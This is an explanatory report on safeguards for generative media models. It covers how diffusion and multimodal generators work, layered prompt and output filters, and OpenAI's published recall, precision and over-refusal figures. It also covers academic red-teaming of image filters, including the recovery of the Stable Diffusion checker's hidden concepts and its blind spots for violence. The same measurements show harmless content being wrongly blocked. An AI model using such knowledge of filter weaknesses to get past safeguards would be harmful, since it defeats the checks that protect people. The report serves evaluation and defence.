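# Safety mechanisms for deployed generative media models: filters, fine-tuning, system prompts and platform rules

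## How a request becomes an image, a video or a voice, and where safeguards sit

Generative media models are programs that produce images, video or sound on request. A user types a description, or uploads a photograph and asks for a change, and receives a new file within seconds or minutes. The same programs can make a nude picture of a classmate, a photograph of a riot that never happened, or a phone message that imitates a relative asking for money. Companies that offer them therefore add four broad kinds of safeguard: filters around the model, changes to the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that are set in training and determine its output), written instructions to the model, and rules for users.

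The generator, the model that makes the file, is only one part of a generative media product. The checks the product applies to requests and their outputs together form its safety stack. What each check can do depends partly on how the generator works.

### From noise to a picture

Most image generators since 2022 have been diffusion models. Their developers start with ordinary pictures and add random noise in many small steps until only static remains. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, give a rule for each step that amounts to this:

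x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε

Here x_t is the picture after t steps, ε is fresh random noise, and β_t is a small number that the developers fix in advance. A neural network receives a noisy picture and the step number and estimates the noise in it. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. Generation reverses the process, starting from pure noise. At each step the network estimates the noise and the program removes some of it, and after many steps a new picture remains.

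The prompt guides every round of denoising. A text encoder, a separate network that has learned which words go with which images, turns the prompt into lists of numbers. Cross-attention, a mechanism inside the denoising network, then calculates how much each word should influence each region of the unfinished picture. If the prompt is "a dog in a red hat", the region where a hat is forming is influenced mostly by "red" and "hat". To save computing time, systems such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, denoise a compressed version of the picture and expand it to full size at the end.

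Developers can intervene at each of these parts to make a model safer. Concept erasure changes a generator, or steers it as it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. It can act on the text encoder, on cross-attention or on the denoising network. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a form of steering that the company used. When a classifier flagged an image as too sexual, the system ran the prompt again and used the same classifier to push the denoising away from such images.

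Video generators work in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the company's first public video generator removed noise from many frames at once, which kept a person looking the same after leaving the shot and coming back. Sound can also be generated this way, since a spectrogram (a chart of which pitches are present at each moment) is a kind of picture. Voice generators usually take text to read aloud and often a short recording of the voice to imitate.

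Newer systems generate images inside a chatbot. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, describe the autoregressive method, which treats a picture like a sentence. An encoder cuts the image into a sequence of tokens from a fixed codebook, the model predicts each token from all those before it, and a decoder turns the finished sequence back into pixels. The probability of the whole image is then a product of single predictions:

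p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_N | x_1, …, x_{N−1})

Many research models now combine the two methods. *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (2026) sorts current models that both understand and generate images into diffusion, autoregressive and hybrid designs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) places the company's commercial image generator in a family of "natively multimodal reasoning models".

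In March 2025, OpenAI switched from DALL·E 3, a diffusion model, to image generation within GPT-4o. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) lists three abilities that brought new risks, which are transforming uploaded pictures, producing photorealistic images, and following detailed instructions, including those for legible text and diagrams. OpenAI kept one safeguard from DALL·E 3, which lets the chat model reply with a refusal before any image is generated. Research on concept erasure developed around diffusion models and has been slower to move beyond them. Xie and colleagues still list new architectures as future work.

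### One request, from upload to publication

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a woman in an office and types, "Show her being led away in handcuffs." The order of the steps varies between products, but OpenAI and Google have published enough to trace a typical path.

The product first checks the account. OpenAI's 2025 rules barred children under 13 and set tighter limits for users the company believed were under 18. It opened Sora only to adults, and at first let only some of them upload pictures of people. Business customers who use a generator through a programming interface (API) may have more control. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lets them set the filtering level for the Imagen generator or turn off the generation of people and faces.

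In a chatbot, the request then goes to a language model together with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model ahead of the user's words. The model may refuse the request. Otherwise, it often rewords the request before passing it to the generator. With DALL·E 3, this rewriting added detail to vague requests, removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. Rewriting is less useful in the handcuffs case because it can delete a name from the text but can't remove the face from the photograph.

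The prompt filter comes next, checking the user's text and uploaded media before the generator starts. For its 2025 image generator, OpenAI used a tool from the child-protection organisation Thorn to compare every upload with known child sexual abuse material. It reported confirmed matches to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and banned the user's account. A classifier also sorted uploads into three groups: no realistic person, a realistic adult, or a realistic child. Pictures with both an adult and a child went into the child group. At launch, users could not edit realistic pictures of children.

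Checking text and images separately misses some harmful requests. An office portrait is harmless, and so is the sentence "take off the jacket and everything under it" in a message about a mannequin, but submitting that sentence with the portrait is a request for a nude image of the person shown. Sora's language-model filter therefore received the prompt and the upload in one call, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a combined analysis that looks for malicious edits.

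The generator now runs, and its training may already prevent the most harmful output. Developers filter training data, and some apply safety fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches a finished model to decline harmful requests or answer them with harmless output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode trained to turn a hostile request into a safe one. In the example of the woman in the office, the model might produce a picture of an obviously different person.

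An output filter examines the finished file before the user sees it. This check is needed because a prompt doesn't reliably predict the image it will produce. Testers of early DALL·E 3 versions got sexual images from prompts made of innocent words. OpenAI's current output filter is a safety reasoning monitor, a multimodal model that reasons about whether content breaks a written policy, and the company also applies it to inputs. Video takes more work to filter because there are many frames and often sound to check. Sora's child-safety classifiers sampled two frames per second, and Sora 2 also passed transcripts of the sound through safety models, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025).

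Some filters check both the prompt and the generated image, while others check only one. Google Cloud's documentation lists filters for sexual content, hate and violence on both. Its filters for toxic language and personal information apply only to the prompt, and its filter for people or faces that a customer has disallowed applies only to the image. The service also returns different signals for a refusal by the model and a block by a filter, so a developer can tell which safeguard acted, though a person using a chat window often cannot.

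If the picture passes, the product adds a provenance mark, which is either metadata or a watermark, to record that AI made the file. C2PA is an industry standard for such metadata, and SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark in the image. OpenAI uses both. These marks don't block any content, and they help only if someone later checks for them.

Moderation continues after delivery. Sora had a public feed with stricter filters, a way for users to report videos, human reviewers, and penalties up to a ban. Once the user posts the handcuffs picture on a social network, that network's rules apply.

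### The same request on a private computer

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who runs it at home has no account that a provider could suspend, writes any system prompt themselves, and can leave out prompt rewriting, the prompt filter, the output filter and the provenance mark. The remaining technical safeguards are those the developer built into the weights through filtered training data, concept erasure or safety fine-tuning, and users can undo much of that with further training. The law still applies, as do the rules of any site where the image is posted.

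### What the safeguards are meant to stop

Non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are the most important categories in company policies and in law. Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. CSAM includes material made with AI. The companies' lists also overlap heavily in other categories. The categories differ in how much of the harm a filter can detect in the file.

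| Harm | What the file shows | What the file leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gore and graphic violence | Nearly everything | Whether the setting is fiction, news or medicine |
| CSAM | Sexual content, apparent age | True age, when a person looks close to 18 |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Nudity, a realistic face | Whether the person exists and agreed |
| Hate and extremist propaganda | Symbols, slogans | Whether the purpose is teaching or recruitment |
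| Encouragement of self-harm | Injuries, instructions | Who will see it |
| Help with weapons or toxins | Legible text, diagrams | Whether the instructions would work |
| Fake evidence and political deception | A realistic event | Whether it happened, and what caption will go with it |
| Impersonation, fraud, defamation | A face or a voice | Whose it is, and who gave permission |
| Copying of artists and brands | Characters, logos, a style | Who holds the rights |

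Gore is easy to filter because a classifier can learn to recognise it from examples. Consent, truth and identity depend on facts outside the image, which a better classifier cannot supply. The same image of a woman in handcuffs could be a film poster for an actress or an employee's attempt to ruin a manager. OpenAI gave the example of a protest scene, which is legitimate as fiction but disinformation when someone presents it as current news. It concluded that preventing every harm of this kind was neither practical nor advisable.

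Companies have found two partial solutions to the problem. One is a blanket rule that makes the missing fact irrelevant, such as the ban on editing any realistic picture of a child. This also blocks legitimate uses, such as a parent brightening a birthday photograph. The other is to collect the missing fact. At launch, Sora 2 blocked videos of real people except users who had opted in through its "cameo" feature, so the system could look up consent instead of guessing.

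### How to count successes and failures

Four measures recur in the evidence, and an invented example can define them. A product receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 are harmless requests from ordinary users and 100 come from red-teamers, testers who deliberately try to make the system break its own rules. The generator produces harmless pictures for 50 of the testers' requests and prohibited pictures for the other 50. The output filter then blocks 40 of the prohibited pictures and, by mistake, 20 pictures that ordinary users had requested.

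- Recall is the share of truly violating items that the filter catches: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that truly violate the policy: 40 of 60, or 67%.
- Over-refusal is the blocking of harmless requests or outputs: 20 of the 900 ordinary requests, or 2.2%.
- Attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts that get prohibited output: 10 of 100, or 10%.

The company could also truthfully report that 99% of all requests ended safely, even though its filter missed one in five prohibited pictures. A percentage therefore means little without its denominator, and a metric's name does not always make the denominator clear. OpenAI used the name "not_unsafe" in March 2025 for a test of whether the whole system produced prohibited output, and in September 2025 for recall. In the invented example, the testers' attempts would score 90% on the first measure and 80%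 on the second.

Precision also depends on how rare violations are. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests were attacks and the filter kept the same error rates, it would catch four prohibited pictures and wrongly block 22 harmless ones, so precision would drop to 15%.

### Changes of method, 2022 to 2026

- 2022: OpenAI filters the training data of DALL·E 2; Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion for anyone to download.
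- 2023: Concept erasure begins to attract wide research interest.
- October 2023: DALL·E 3 combines prompt rewriting by ChatGPT with blocklists and with classifiers on both prompts and images.
- December 2024: Sora brings language-model filters that examine text and uploads together, and frame-by-frame sampling of video.
- March 2025: OpenAI moves image generation into the chatbot and adds a safety reasoning monitor for outputs.
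- September 2025: Sora 2 adds checks on transcripts of the sound and opt-in consent for a person's likeness.
- April 2026: ChatGPT Images 2.0 adds training to turn hostile requests into safe images, and a biological-risk policy for pictures.
- September 2026: ChatGPT Images 2.5 uses language-model policy checks before generation and adds the SynthID watermark.
- November 2026: OpenAI (2026) publishes a model card for its CSAM image classifier, with guidance on fitting it into a child-safety system.

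OpenAI's weekly image output has grown quickly. On September 8, 2026, its *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) put the figure at more than 3 billion images. By November 4, the figure in its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) was 4 billion. At that volume, a failure rate of one image in a million means 4,000 failures a week.

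## What developers measure in their own products

Normally, only the company that runs a generator can see the pictures its filters stopped. An outside tester who gets a refusal may not learn what the picture would have shown or which check blocked it. Recall is therefore hard to measure from outside, because it requires a count of every violating picture, including those that never reached a user. OpenAI publishes such measurements in its system cards, the documents on risks, tests and safeguards that accompany its new models. The cards for Sora 2 (September 2025), ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) all include results, but the results measure different things.

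### Three checks on one request

Images 2.0 checks a request at three points. Safety classifiers can refuse it at the start. The safety reasoning monitor then examines all inputs to the image tool and, later, the finished image.

The text that reaches the image tool may differ from what the user typed, so the first two checks are not redundant. A chatbot can reword a request, and in the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 it can also add material from a web search.

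OpenAI reports results for a prompt layer and an image layer. It doesn't say how many of its test prompts, if any, came with an uploaded photograph. That matters for sexual deepfakes because editing a photograph is an obvious way to make a nude picture of a real person.

### What each layer caught

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts it had designed to produce prohibited pictures in every category it tracks. In the faster "instant" mode, the generator made 3,112 pictures from these prompts. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and by the consensus of those judgments, 685 pictures (22.0%) broke the rules.

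OpenAI then worked out which of the 685 pictures each layer would have stopped on its own. The image layer caught 598, the prompt layer caught 529, and at least one of the two caught 658, so both layers must have caught the same 469 pictures (598 + 529 − 658).

| | Prompt layer caught | Prompt layer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image layer caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image layer missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
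| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The 27 pictures that both layers missed would have reached the user. If the layers failed independently, the expected number would be the total multiplied by the two miss rates:

685 × (87/685) × (156/685) ≈ 20

The actual number was about a third higher, so the layers tended somewhat to fail on the same pictures. The prompt layer caught 78% of the pictures that the image layer caught, but only 69% of those that the image layer missed. This would be expected if some requests are hard for any filter, such as those that use innocent words to get an ambiguous picture.

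The gap is small, though. If the layers were independent, a chi-squared test gives about a 5% chance of an association at least this strong, so luck could explain some or all of it. The mix of categories could explain some of it too. If both layers are good at spotting nudity and poor at spotting fraud, their misses will be correlated in the pooled figures even if they are independent within each category. The Images 2.0 card has no breakdown by category that would settle this.

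The prompt layer catches violating pictures that the image layer misses. The image layer alone would have let through 87 pictures, and adding the prompt layer cut that to 27. Multiplying the two layers' miss rates would have predicted that 2.9% of violating pictures get through, when the real figure was 3.9%. That error is modest here, but it would grow with each additional layer that tends to miss the same pictures.

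OpenAI also emphasises that 99.1% of the test ended in a safe output, but this includes the 2,427 pictures that were harmless before any filtering. The remaining 0.9% is a rate per picture, and a user can try more than once. If each attempt had the same independent chance of producing a prohibited picture, 100 attempts would produce at least one 58% of the time. In practice, some requests will probably never work while others work often, and the company may suspend the account first.

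### Training the model to give a safe answer

Thinking mode lets the system reason about a request, search the web and make several images from one prompt. OpenAI trains it to turn hostile requests into safe ones using a method called Safe Completions. The company also uses this method for text, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section on it.

OpenAI's first run of the 3,112 prompts in thinking mode produced too few violating pictures to measure recall well, so it ran the prompts again until it had 6,944 pictures.

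| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |
| Expected misses if the layers were independent | 20 | 56 |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

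The model made violating pictures less than a third as often in thinking mode as in instant mode, but violating pictures that got past the filters made up almost the same share of all pictures. If the filters had kept their recall from instant mode, that share would have been only about 0.26%.

Combined recall is probably lower because the training dealt mainly with blatant requests, which the filters would have caught anyway, and left those whose harm is hard for both the model and the filters to recognise. The prompt layer's fall from 77% to 48% fits this explanation. The overlap calculation does too. Independent layers would have missed about 56 pictures and the real layers missed 58, so the lower combined recall comes almost entirely from each layer doing worse on the remaining pictures, not from shared misses. Alternatively, thinking mode may change requests so much that the original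 prompt becomes a poorer guide to the picture. It isn't possible to separate the two explanations using the published totals.

OpenAI argues that instant mode is no less safe than thinking mode, even though it produces violating pictures more often, because the filters make up the difference. That is correct on this test, but only while the filters work. Without them, more than one in five of these prompts would produce a prohibited picture in instant mode, compared with one in fifteen in thinking mode. Training also gives some users a usable picture instead of a refusal.

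The thinking-mode figures are less precise than a reader might expect from a sample of 6,944. OpenAI got the extra pictures by repeating the same prompts, so one prompt that regularly gets past the filters can add several misses to the total.

### Who decides what counts as a violation

OpenAI wrote the policy, designed the prompts, chose the grader and built the filters. The results may still be accurate, but they all depend on the grader's judgement of what is violating, which OpenAI doesn't report comparing with human reviewers' judgement. It also doesn't say whether "consensus" means all ten judgements or most of them. Requiring all ten to agree would exclude borderline pictures from the violating group, and those are probably the hardest for filters to classify.

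Errors shared by the grader and the filters are a bigger problem. Both are AI systems that apply OpenAI's policies. If the grader mistakes a prohibited picture for a harmless one, the picture is left out of the count of 685, so a filter that makes the same mistake isn't recorded as having missed it. If the grader was wrong about just 1% of the 2,427 pictures it passed, and the filters missed those too, the number of prohibited pictures that got through would rise from 27 to 51.

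By the time of Images 2.0, OpenAI had also shifted its standard from checking content against a list of banned types towards judging the risk of a harmful result. This may be a better way to judge pictures, but it could change which pictures count as violating, and that alone can raise or lower recall.

Outside testers choose their own prompts and apply their own judgement, and they sometimes report worse results than developers do. For example, research by the AI security company Mindgard led to the IBTimes UK story *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*. A product can have a low failure rate on a fixed set of prompts and still fail seriously on others.

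### Images 2.5 and results by category

OpenAI tested both versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0 on the same prompts. It sorted the results into three outcomes: the system made a harmless picture, the safety stack blocked the request or picture, or a prohibited picture would have reached the user. OpenAI published these results by category for the first time in its Images 2 series.

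| Category | Sunburst: harmless picture | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: prohibited picture shown | Flare: prohibited picture shown | Images 2.0: prohibited picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
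| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

The importance of filters varied by category. Sunburst produced a harmless picture for only about one in ten sexual requests, so nearly all the protection came from blocking. If the filters failed, sexual content would be the first category to check for harm. Much less of the protection depended on filters for political requests, where Sunburst produced a harmless picture nine times in ten.

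The wrongdoing category had the highest rate of prohibited pictures for both new versions. In that category, blocks made up 10.2 of the 13.1 percentage points of unsafe outcomes for Sunburst, which implies a recall of about 78%. The same calculation gives more than 99% for sexual content. These rough estimates will be too high if some of the blocked requests would have led to harmless pictures, but the difference between the categories is still large. A plausible reason is that nudity is visible in the picture, while a forged receipt can look like a real one.

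The table has no separate row for some of the most important harms. The "Other" row combines fabricated or compromising depictions of real people with religious satire, jailbreak attempts and requests based on images, so readers can't tell how often a damaging fake of a real person gets past the safeguards. The table also has no row for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), although OpenAI published a separate evaluation of its CSAM classifier in November 2026.

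The overall share of prohibited pictures fell from 1.64% with Images 2.0 to 1.09% with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, but OpenAI found no statistically significant change overall or in any category. It used the exact McNemar test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only the prompts where their outcomes differed. The test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if each of those prompts were equally likely to favour either system.

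With failures this rare, the test can detect only large changes. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts, but the percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193. If so, Images 2.0 let through four prohibited pictures, Flare two and Sunburst one. Even if Sunburst fixed three failures and added none, the test would give p = 0.25, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Reaching that threshold would take at least six changes, all in the same direction. The extremism figures fit a set of 39 prompts, in which the fall from 2.56% to zero would be a difference of one picture. The results are therefore compatible with either no improvement or a substantial one.

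The statistically significant changes were in how the system avoided harm. Both new versions made harmless pictures more often than Images 2.0 did and triggered fewer blocks. OpenAI made 60 comparisons (three outcomes for two models, overall and in nine categories) and didn't adjust for that number. If nothing had changed, about three at most would be expected to look significant by chance. Twelve did, so at least some of the shift is probably real, though the twelve aren't separate discoveries because the outcomes are closely related.

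The two cards also disagree about Images 2.0. In April, 0.87% of its pictures in instant mode and 0.84% in thinking mode were prohibited and got past the filters. In September, OpenAI reported 1.64% for the same product. It doesn't explain the change, which could come from different prompts, a different grader, the choice of mode or a change in the safeguards. Only comparisons within one card are safe, because comparing April's figure for Images 2.0 with September's figure for Sunburst would suggest that safety had got worse, while the September figures for both products suggest that it had improved.

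The newer card also omits separate figures for the prompt layer and the image layer, so readers can't repeat the overlap calculation for Images 2.5.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, with faster generation and the ability to make GIFs. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's site for system cards, lists one for Images 2.6 that covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. Filtering GIFs poses some of the same difficulties as filtering video, because the filter has to consider a sequence of frames.

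### Sora 2 and the cost of blocking

A filter that blocked everything would have perfect recall and would have scored 100% on the "safe output" measure in the Images 2.0 card, which has no penalty for blocking harmless pictures. The Images 2.5 card counts harmless pictures and blocks separately, but OpenAI doesn't report how many blocks were mistakes. It did measure such mistakes for its video generator, Sora 2.

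The Sora 2 safety stack examined prompts, video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of each scene. CSAM classifiers and a safety reasoning monitor then examined any video that got past the input checks.

OpenAI tested this stack by giving thousands of prompts from red-teaming to a "helpful-only" version of the generator, which tries to do whatever the user asks. OpenAI graded the resulting videos and measured how many of the violating ones the stack blocked and how many of the harmless ones it let through. The table shows both results as error rates.

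| Category | Violating videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion that breaks policy | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

Self-harm had both the lowest rate of misses and the highest rate of mistaken blocks, which is the usual result of a cautious threshold. Many classifiers give each item a score, and the company chooses the threshold at which it blocks an item. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless content, such as a film about recovery from depression. OpenAI may well have decided that missing a self-harm video is worse than mistakenly blocking several harmless ones.

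Thresholds don't explain all the results in the table. The stack did better on extremism and hate than on violence by both measures, which suggests that violating and harmless videos are easier to tell apart in that category. It also did better on sexual content when a real person's likeness was involved. This could be because a company can ban all sexual content about real people but has to make finer distinctions for invented characters.

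Even a low rate of over-refusal can affect many people. Suppose that one in 1,000 videos contains prohibited violence. At the rates in the table, the stack would catch 95 of the 100 violating videos in a batch of 100,000 and wrongly block about 3,000 harmless ones. The true number of mistaken blocks is probably lower, because the harmless videos in the test came from prompts written to be hard to judge, and ordinary videos are easier.

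A developer complained in *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that the company's image service was rejecting prompts that always worked in ChatGPT, even with moderation set to "low". One prompt described two women in goth make-up and leotards presenting a television aerobics class. According to the error record, the output filter blocked the picture as sexual. The picture may have been more revealing than the prompt, and one complaint can't establish how common the problem is, but it suggests that safeguards can behave differently in two products built on the same generator. Google Cloud's customers can also set the level of filtering on Imagen, so a single failure rate would not describe every product that uses it.

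The recall figures for Sora 2 (at least 95% in every category) and Images 2.0 in thinking mode (87.5%) aren't comparable. Sora 2's filters were tested on the output of a model that complied with every request, including the most blatant. The filters in thinking mode were tested only on the violating pictures that the model still produced after safety training, which were probably harder to recognise.

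Another reason the Sora 2 figures may overstate how well the filters work is that OpenAI used what it learned from red-teaming to adjust its prompt filters, blocklists and thresholds, and also drew the test prompts from red-teaming. The company doesn't say whether it kept the two sets of prompts separate. If it didn't, the test partly measured how well it had fixed problems it already knew about.

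### A biology policy for pictures

A labelled chart can contain the same dangerous instructions as a written answer, and a filter that checks only the chatbot's text would not detect them.

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking AI abilities that could cause severe harm. Testers asked for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biological toxins and other dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and found that a limited number were accurate enough that they could give a novice real help.

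In response, OpenAI applied the safeguards it uses for models with "High" biological capability. It wrote an image-specific version of its biological-risk policy, and the safety reasoning monitor checks everything that enters or leaves the generator against it. If an uploaded or generated image breaks the policy, generation stops. Other AI models and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse across conversations, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved.

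OpenAI assembled 772 images in this risk category to test the monitor. It reports that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its filters for text about biology, but gives neither figure. Without those figures, an outsider can't judge whether the monitor misses one such image in a hundred or one in five. Keeping the images secret is reasonable because they might be dangerous, but publishing two percentages seems unlikely to help an attacker much.

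OpenAI tested Images 2.5 on biological and cybersecurity knowledge, using tests it had written for language models. It told the image generator to draw its answers and show its reasoning in the picture, and graded only the final answers. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the "High" threshold in either field, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

That result is consistent with the expert's finding about Images 2.0, because the later test measured how well a generator can answer hard questions by itself, while the expert judged whether a finished picture would be useful to a novice. A generator could do badly on that test and still turn dangerous information into a clear diagram, particularly if the user, a language model or a web search supplied the facts. The precaution is therefore reasonable even for a generator with little biological knowledge.

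## Laboratory tests of prompt and image filters

OpenAI's figures come from complete products, and outsiders can't repeat its tests without the company's prompts, pictures and filters. Academic researchers usually take a filter that anyone can download or buy access to, run it on prompts or pictures that people have already labelled, and count the mistakes. Because they have the whole test set, they can calculate recall. But the filters they can get are often not the ones inside ChatGPT or Gemini.

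### How filters decide

The simplest filter is a word blocklist. It compares each word of the prompt with a list of forbidden terms and blocks the request if it finds a match. This takes about a millisecond, and anyone can see why a request failed, but it ignores context. A list that contains "naked" blocks a request for a picture of a naked mole-rat, and it allows any harmful request that uses none of the listed words.

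Developers train a text classifier by labeling thousands of prompts as harmful or harmless and adjusting a neural network until the harmful ones get high scores. The product then blocks every prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. The classifier can learn that "shoot" is harmless next to "wedding", but it can also learn accidental patterns in its training data. Changing the policy usually requires new labels and more training.

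Other filters compare embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that an encoder produces from texts or pictures. Items with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The filter stores the embeddings of prohibited concepts and blocks any text or picture whose embedding is too close to one of them. Developers can prohibit another concept by storing its embedding. Latent Guard, a research tool, does this for prompts, and the original Stable Diffusion safety checker did it for pictures.

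Image classifiers score the finished picture. One of them, NudeNet, was trained on labelled photographs. Many others add a small trained layer to CLIP, an OpenAI network that places pictures and captions in the same embedding space.

The newest type is a guard model, a language or multimodal model that reads a written policy and applies it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes a policy and a piece of text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. An operator can change the rules by editing the policy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports two limits that OpenAI acknowledges. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate on subtle risks, and reasoning takes more time and computing power. OpenAI's production monitor for images works on the same principle. (Hash matching is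 a different method, which recognises copies of known files.)

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blacked out some finished pictures. Its developers published the filter's code but did not document it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues used the code to determine how the filter worked (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022).

The filter first runs the picture through CLIP to get an embedding, e. It then compares e with 17 stored vectors, c_1 to c_17, each of which represents a prohibited concept. The measure is cosine similarity:

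cos(e, c_i) = (e · c_i) / (‖e‖ ‖c_i‖)

The cosine similarity, cos(e, c_i), equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold, t_i, and the filter blocks the picture if cos(e, c_i) > t_i for any of the 17 concepts.

Three further vectors represent "special care" concepts. If the picture is close to one of these, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds. In an example with invented numbers, a picture that scores 0.19 for a concept with a threshold of 0.20 normally passes. If it also resembles a special-care concept and the threshold drops to 0.18, the filter blocks it.

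The developers had published the filter's 17 concepts as embedding vectors, without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues calculated embeddings for long lists of likely words and looked for matches. They recovered 15 of the concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, so the filter did not screen for gore, other violence, or realistic pictures of real people in invented situations.

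The three special-care concepts all described children. They made the filter stricter about sexual pictures of children but gave no protection against violent ones, because the filter had no violence threshold that they could lower. Some sexual pictures of adults also got through, because a single vector is a coarse summary of a picture.

The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the prohibited concepts.

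The developers told the researchers that they had hidden the words to spare users from explicit content. Rando and colleagues thought this reason was fair but didn't justify the secrecy. Determined people could still recover the list, while people who built apps on Stable Diffusion were kept from learning that they needed a separate filter for violence.

### Filters for finished pictures

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested the Stable Diffusion checker and seven other image filters on the same collection. They gathered pictures from the web and from Lexica, a gallery of AI-made images, by searching for terms from 11 categories in OpenAI's DALL·E content policy. Three of the researchers labelled 12,932 pictures and set aside 2,786 that they couldn't classify, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe.

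Their main measure was the F1 score, which is low if either precision or recall is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter that blocked everything would have 100% recall and 40% precision on this collection, for an F1 of 0.57. GPT-4V, an OpenAI multimodal model, had the best overall score at 0.71, but the open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP scored 0.55 and 0.56, slightly worse than blocking everything.

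The filters were much better at some categories than others. GPT-4V scored 0.85 on sexual content but only 0.42 on hate, where it missed 14% of the unsafe pictures and flagged 43% of the safe ones. Q16, an older classifier, missed more of the unsafe hate pictures (31%) but flagged fewer of the safe ones (17%). Both failed to recognise some neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols.

On sexual content, the Stable Diffusion checker scored 0.83 for pictures from the web but 0.73 for AI-made ones. Several other filters also scored lower on AI-made pictures. Qu and colleagues traced part of the drop to styles and layouts that are common in AI-made pictures but rare in the photographs used to train some classifiers. MultiHeaded, a classifier trained only on AI-made pictures, scored 0.82 on those and 0.69 on web pictures. A filter's score on photographs is therefore a poor guide to how well it will check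 a generator's output.

Some of the filters' apparent mistakes may be matters of opinion, since the annotators' agreement was only 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A product with a different policy could reasonably block different content.

Jin, Weng and colleagues presented the second large comparison, *JailbreakDiffBench*, at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025. Their image test used 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful pictures from ten generators. GPT-4o caught 86% of the harmful pictures and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. The best small classifier caught 55% and flagged 6%. Microsoft's Azure moderation service caught 21%, and OpenAI's public moderation service caught 4%.

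That last figure is very different from the 87% that OpenAI reported for the image layer of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in instant mode. The two results are compatible because the public service and the filter inside ChatGPT are different systems, tested on different pictures under different policies. Using the public service to estimate how well ChatGPT's own filter works would therefore give a badly misleading answer.

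Large multimodal models are also expensive to run as filters. Classifying 1,000 pictures with GPT-4V cost Qu and colleagues about $20 and took 50 minutes. OpenAI now reports 4 billion pictures a week, which would cost $80 million to check at that price. Newer models may well be cheaper, but the cost explains why many products still use small classifiers.

### Filters for prompts

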